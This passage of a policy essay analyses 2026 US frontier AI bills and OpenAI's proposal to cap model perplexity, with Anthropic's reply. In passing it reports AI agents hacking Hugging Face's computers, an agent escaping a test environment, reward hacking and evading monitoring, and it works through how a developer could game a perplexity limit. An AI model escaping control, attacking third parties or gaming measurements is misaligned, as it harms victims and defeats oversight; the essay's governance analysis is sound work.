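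The July bill added some control. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new Commerce Department official who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

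This rule requires a result, but nobody can calculate with any confidence whether a model achieves it. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Current tests can't establish which probability is right. The rule would also let a more useful model carry more risk.

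The penalties are easier to assess. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, the developer that avoided a month's delay to save $5 million could face a fine of up to $30 million. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable 90-day periods on a final one. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would limit the administration's informal blocking of releases.

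The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The same issue had divided supporters of the June draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful overall. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version leaves stronger state laws alone and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

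Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the outline of a stricter bill on 19 November. Their SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

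The sponsors published draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI, the government's center for testing AI, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

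A day later Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) had reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week or so. Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the three serious bills under consideration in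 December.

### A minimum standard that rises with practice

ARI's blueprint explains in the most detail how a regulator could set a standard for a danger it can't measure. It covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would write a safety framework covering five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
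- cyberattacks;
- AI that automates AI research;
- large-scale manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
- models that act against their developer's wishes or escape its control.

For each danger, the developer would explain how it tests a model, why those tests are good enough, what result would force it to act and when it would notify the government. So far the blueprint resembles the state laws, but the regulator would then compare the frameworks, add evidence from its own examinations and from independent research, and write minimum standards that every framework had to meet. It would repeat this process on a fixed schedule.

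In the earlier example of the biology student and the virus, company A withheld any model that got the student through half of the steps, while company B withheld a model only if it got the student through all of them. California's law allowed both thresholds. Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator could see that company A is able to operate with the stricter threshold and make it the minimum. Company B would have to adopt it, and company A could no longer loosen it.

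The EPA sets technology-based limits in much the same way. A company can't easily call such a standard impossible when a competitor already meets it.

AI safeguards are harder to compare than treatments for factory waste, though. A regulator can see that withholding a model at half of the steps is stricter than waiting for all of them. But if one developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and another uses software to detect them, the regulator needs a reliable test to tell which is safer. Without one, it may require the most common or most expensive precaution instead of the safest. There are also few AI developers. The Clean Air Act bases limits in large industries on the cleanest 12 percent of plants, but 12 percent of five AI developers is less than one company.

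ARI does not propose a formula of that kind. The regulator would consider what developers have shown to be feasible when setting the minimum, but could require more than any company yet does. This guards against a weak minimum if every company in the industry is careless. But it loses part of the advantage of a technology-based limit, because a developer could again argue that the requirement is impossible to meet.

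A rising minimum standard may discourage developers from revealing what safeguards they can build. If company A invents a costly safeguard, the regulator may require it permanently. But A's competitors would have to pay for it too, so A might welcome the rule. Whether A would reveal the safeguard probably depends on whether it is cheaper for A than for its competitors.

The regulator could replace an old requirement with a better one, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. Suppose the rules require people to review a fifth of the code that AI writes, and a developer wants to use an automated monitor instead. To approve the change, the regulator would have to know that the monitor catches at least as many dangerous errors. If the regulator can't measure that, it may keep an outdated method.

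When a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would have the developer stop work or deployment until they settle the dispute. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Dutch law did on farmers who wanted permits near protected natural areas. It is a reasonable precaution for a model that might help someone build a weapon. But researchers disagree about many AI safeguards, so if the rule also applied to minor disputes, it could stop much harmless work.

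ARI adds an emergency power for dangers the standards don't cover. A senior official could immediately halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Developers would also report how far AI has automated their research, both every quarter and within four business days of a major change. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people review. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that listed companies file for investors. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

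### Government examiners or private verifiers

ARI would eventually let private verifiers help check whether a developer follows its framework, but would always leave it to the government to judge whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit law covers only whether developers follow their own policies.

The change would take place in three phases. In the first, government examiners would do all the work. In the second, once enough qualified verifiers existed for a given danger, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the third, two verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The government would still carry out some examinations itself. If the two verifiers reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate.

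Supporters of private certification want to develop the verifiers first. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests don't exist yet and that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to create them. Small groups such as METR now do much of the best independent testing, with whatever access they can negotiate. A law requiring large developers to buy verification would give these groups a steady income and attract competitors.

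The argument explains why someone would invest in tests, but not why those tests would be strict. A developer choosing between two licensed verifiers has a reason to pick the more lenient one, and a verifier that fails a customer's model may lose the customer. ARI would reduce this pressure by paying verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of a verifier's revenue may come from one developer, and rotating the examiners. These measures seem necessary to me because customers and regulators can't readily check a verifier's judgment against what a model does.

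Government examiners would need the same tests as private verifiers, and those tests do not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a federal blueprint from OpenAI because its main requirements depended on evaluation methods that nobody had developed. Unlike private verifiers, government staff could admit that a test was inconclusive without losing a client. ARI thinks the government can hire people with the necessary expertise but may not have enough of them to examine every developer continuously, which is its main reason for involving private verifiers.

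The White House is acting before Congress decides. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. In August, ARI thought no healthy market for such auditors existed.

### A waiting period before AI builds its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. The outline lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the field as a whole. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

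One of the speed limits would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is a design standard, because the developer has to wait whether or not the model is dangerous, and has complied once the time is up.

To illustrate the effect of the wait, suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build its successor. For simplicity, assume the developer does no work on the successor during a 60-day wait.

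| Model | Days to build | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | 60 | Day 180 | Day 240 |
| Third | 30 | Day 210 | Day 330 |
| Fourth | 15 | Day 225 | Day 405 |

Without the wait, the fourth model arrives 15 days after the third, which leaves little time for testing. The wait extends the gap to 75 days. The rule has the greatest effect when progress is fastest, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the pace. In practice the delay would be shorter, because older models and human researchers could keep working.

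An evaluator inside the company could check compliance by looking at which models its researchers used and when. Deciding when the rule applies would be harder, since someone would have to measure whether a model is "much stronger" than the last. A developer might also divide one large improvement into five small ones, none of which triggered a wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, but the rule would still depend on a capability test.

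The wait gives testers time, which METR had too little of when it assessed Claude Mythos 5, but it doesn't make a model safer by itself. Sixty days may be enough to find a fault that appears in ordinary testing, but not one that takes six months of use to appear.

### Should the law prescribe methods?

One argument for prescribing methods is that inspectors can check whether companies follow them. An official can find out whether evaluators had access to a model, whether a company reported an incident on time, or whether it waited 60 days, but has no instrument to measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Smith and Randle defended compulsory scrubbers on similar grounds.

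A prescribed method also applies before anyone is hurt and leaves the developer less room to choose a convenient standard. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for government-set standards, arguing that technology companies had shown they could not be trusted to set their own safety rules.

The main objection is that prescribed methods go out of date. Suppose a law requires a person to review 10 percent of the changes AI makes to a developer's code. If AI makes 100 changes a day, a reviewer with eight hours can spend 48 minutes on each of the 10 selected changes. If it makes 10,000, the same reviewer must check 1,000 and has about 29 seconds for each. The company would still comply, but the review would be almost worthless. ARI tries to avoid this by also asking whether reviewers have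 enough time and information to assess the work.

No one knows a sufficient set of methods, either. A developer could take every precaution now in use and still release a dangerous model. Staff may also stop looking for problems once they complete the required list, especially if completing it protects the company from lawsuits. ARI would not offer that protection.

These objections apply most strongly to a law that treats its list of methods as complete. They apply less to a few requirements that stay useful as the technology changes, such as giving evaluators access and reporting incidents promptly. Technical safeguards fit better in standards that a regulator can revise, since Congress would take too long to amend a statute each time researchers found a better safeguard.

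In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues recommended that AI regulation begin with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. They argued that the risks were poorly understood, many safety practices were new and developers were best placed to improve them. Meanwhile, regulators would supervise developers closely and urgently build up their own expertise. As knowledge grew, the requirements would probably shift towards specific rules, such as one requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities by a given procedure.

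Lawmakers have followed the first step more closely than the rest. The state laws and the EU Code begin with broad topics, but the states have not added close supervision. ARI's cycle could move regulation from principles to rules by turning what developers have learned into requirements. No government has yet completed that sequence for frontier AI, so it remains untested. The approach also assumes that regulators can learn roughly as fast as developers change their methods, which looks harder in 2026 than it may have in 2024.

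### Duty of care and liability

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Senate draft would apply this duty to AI by requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Because the duty is general, it can cover dangers that no regulator has thought of, but a developer may not know what counts as reasonable until a court decides, perhaps years later.

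Liability makes a company pay for harm. The SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, the victim could have a stronger claim without waiting for a regulator to write a rule about such attacks. Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents. Liability could work well for harms of this size, where the victim is easy to identify and the developer can afford to pay.

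Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is well worth buying. But a developer worth $50 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $50 million, half of what it costs. On purely financial grounds, the developer would skip it. A developer worth $500 billion would buy it, but even the richest companies would undervalue protection against losses larger than their own wealth.

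Victims of a biological attack might also struggle to prove that a model had helped the attacker, and compensation can't undo deaths. For these reasons, the Senate draft and the SAFE AI bill combine duties after the fact with a power to stop a model before it does harm. That power works only if someone recognizes the danger in time.

### Opposition and prospects

Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. A leading developer that already employs safety testers could afford new requirements more easily than a newcomer, and might support them for that reason.

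The proposals partly address this by exempting smaller companies. ARI's blueprint would exempt a newcomer that has spent less than $100 million on training in the past year. But a company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI would soon pass that figure. It would then have to meet standards based partly on what those companies do, even if it had found a different way to make its models safe.

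Anthropic's critics on the other side also suspect self-interest. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a narrow power to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and threaten harm on the scale set in California's law. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and the bill would override some state laws.

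In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. The dispute shows that a company can shape regulation to its advantage by asking for weak rules as well as strict ones, so its support for a bill is weak evidence of the bill's quality.

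Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump could veto a bill. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If the president signed it in March 2027, most developers' new duties would begin in September 2028.

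## The proposal to limit AI capability by a measured score

None of the bills in Congress sets a numerical limit on how capable a model may become. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on such limits among themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Developers could exceed each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

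Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

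A performance standard needs a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. OpenAI has offered the requirement and a candidate for the test, but not the number. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and regulators have no accepted test for that either. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the two principles as a way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because Pachocki published figures that developers could use to set a limit.

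OpenAI wants shared limits because a company that stops alone falls behind. In September, after one of its agents broke out of a test environment, the company temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost".

### How perplexity works

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for outputs that score well. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, using text that the developer kept out of the training data.

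Suppose a model gives the actual next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A word with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so the three words cost 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2. The perplexity is 2² = 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. For *N* words,

perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *N*.

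A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The table gives the losses Pachocki published, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from these losses, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do. The last column is a geometric average.

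| | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Between the first and third rows, OpenAI's models went from answering questions in a chat window to solving open problems in mathematics, even though the differences look small.

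### Why a regulator might want it

Measuring perplexity takes few resources. A computer runs the model over the test text once and averages the results, without the volunteers and expert graders that an uplift trial needs. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Pachocki prefers perplexity to standard benchmarks, which he considers open to interpretation and easy to game.

The score is also continuous and hard to saturate. Models outgrow most benchmarks, but they can keep getting slightly better at predicting text. The score has a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable, but nobody knows where it is. Researchers can also estimate a model's final loss from smaller training runs and track the loss during the main run, so a developer could stop before crossing a limit.

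Perplexity is a better measure than computing power because it reflects what the training achieved. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The American state laws may therefore not cover some of the models they were written for. A loss limit would account for an improvement in pretraining whether it came from more computing or a better method.

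Choosing the limit would be harder than measuring a model's score. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", measures how well a model predicts a text, whereas an IQ score compares a person with other people. A regulator choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 could not know in advance which dangerous abilities, if any, models would gain between those scores.

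### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

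Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. To illustrate this, he compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table uses his figures, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and adds two invented limits.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index | Blocked by a loss limit of 0.90? | Blocked by an index limit of 140? |
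|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organization, Anthropic adapted the index from one that Epoch AI publishes, and most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are private. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the scores, but public data support Kaplan's point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.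 The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over that period.

Loss has been a better guide since then. It began falling again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's models made large gains in 2026.

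Some other things that matter for safety have no effect on the score either. Reasoning at length before answering does not improve a model's perplexity, even if it lets the model solve much harder problems. Perplexity also does not measure how well a model uses tools, whether it will deceive its user, or how much harm it could do. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to other software.

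### Moving the work to another stage

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns the reward, so a task with a faulty automatic check can teach it reward hacking. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

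American utilities reacted similarly to the 1971 sulfur rule. It covered only new power plants, so the utilities kept running their old ones.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had raised a related problem with laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs. He thought pretraining might be "hitting a wall". It was not, but his concern about rules that cover only one source of progress still applies.

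Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best available estimate of how much a cap would slow AI down. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their pretrained versions' perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, on text written after their training. He estimated that capability among models with equal perplexity rose by 6.9 index points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

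If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. But companies built these models without a cap on perplexity. Under a cap, they would have moved staff and computing power to reinforcement learning, so the slowdown could be smaller. It could also be larger if reinforcement learning eventually needs better pretrained models.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit on pre-training perplexity.

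Pachocki had acknowledged part of the problem before Kaplan replied, listing advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. He also listed the unknown floor, the difficulty of comparing companies, and the gap between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on. His phrase "perplexity and other measurements" would also allow the additions Kaplan wants. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Floats an AI Stopping Point* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 7 December, that "we must establish a stopping point" and called this a hard coordination problem, especially internationally.

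### Getting a worse score on purpose

A perplexity cap would give a developer a reason to make its model score badly, whereas on most benchmarks it wants the model to score well. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a company that builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on any text with a Z in it would be infinite.

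A less obvious version would be enough to get under a limit. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.65 and the limit forbids anything below 0.76. The company trains the model to give a probability of one in a billion to certain tokens that make up 1 percent of the test text. Each of those tokens now adds ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7 to the total, and the average loss becomes

0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.85.

The model appears to be well within the limit, although it has lost almost none of its ability. Kaplan thinks companies could evade a limit in ways like this while giving up almost nothing.

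Honest design choices can also change the score, such as how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 200 bits. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, it uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. If the other divides it into 50 longer tokens, it uses 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

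Larsen and colleagues add that a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words. Their next-token scores could then get worse for reasons unrelated to the limit, and an auditor might struggle to tell whether the company had cheated.

### What repairs would cost

Measuring bits per character instead of bits per token would remove the distortion caused by tokens, with almost no extra work. If the passage in the example has 400 characters, both models score half a bit per character. Ivanov made a similar adjustment.

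An independent body could also test every company's models on the same secret text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily. A company would gain nothing by memorizing the text, because its model would get a lower loss and hit the limit sooner. But a company that knew the test consisted of computer code could make its pretrained model worse at code and restore the skill later. If it didn't know what kind of text to expect, it would have to weaken the model more broadly.

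The testers would need fresh text for each round, and enough of it for a precise result. They would also need access to the pretrained model, before it was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Companies guard such models closely, so the tests would probably have to take place on the companies' own computers. Keeping the text secret would still not stop the trick with the letter Z.

To catch that, auditors would have to read the training code and data. They could also briefly train the model further to see whether hidden abilities returned. If companies had to report changes in training, such as a new way of dividing text, auditors would know where to look. But developers change their methods constantly, and the reports would contain some of their most valuable secrets. The regulator would also need to hire people skilled enough to tell an innocent change from an evasive one, and those people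 could earn more at the companies they audit.

Kaplan would prefer to fix the problem by tracking several measures together. Besides loss, he would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures on AI-led research, oversight of agents, and the use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it planned to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor these figures.

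Using several measures brings back the problems of capability tests, including benchmarks that models outgrow, and requires a rule for when the measures disagree. With the two invented limits in the table, blocking any model over either limit would have stopped o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, while blocking only models over both would have stopped none of them. The first rule is safer, but under it a single faulty measure could block a model.

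None of these repairs addresses what happens when the cap is raised. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that the cap stopped their company from using in full. Once the cap rose, the company could apply them all at once, and capability might jump. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could do the same earlier. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods, but an inspector can check a model's loss far more easily than they can check what its designers have learned.

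They still favor the cap as proposed, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a delay is useful even if some of the lost progress is made up later, and that developers could close loopholes as they find them. Their argument depends on companies also limiting reinforcement learning before it makes the first limit irrelevant.
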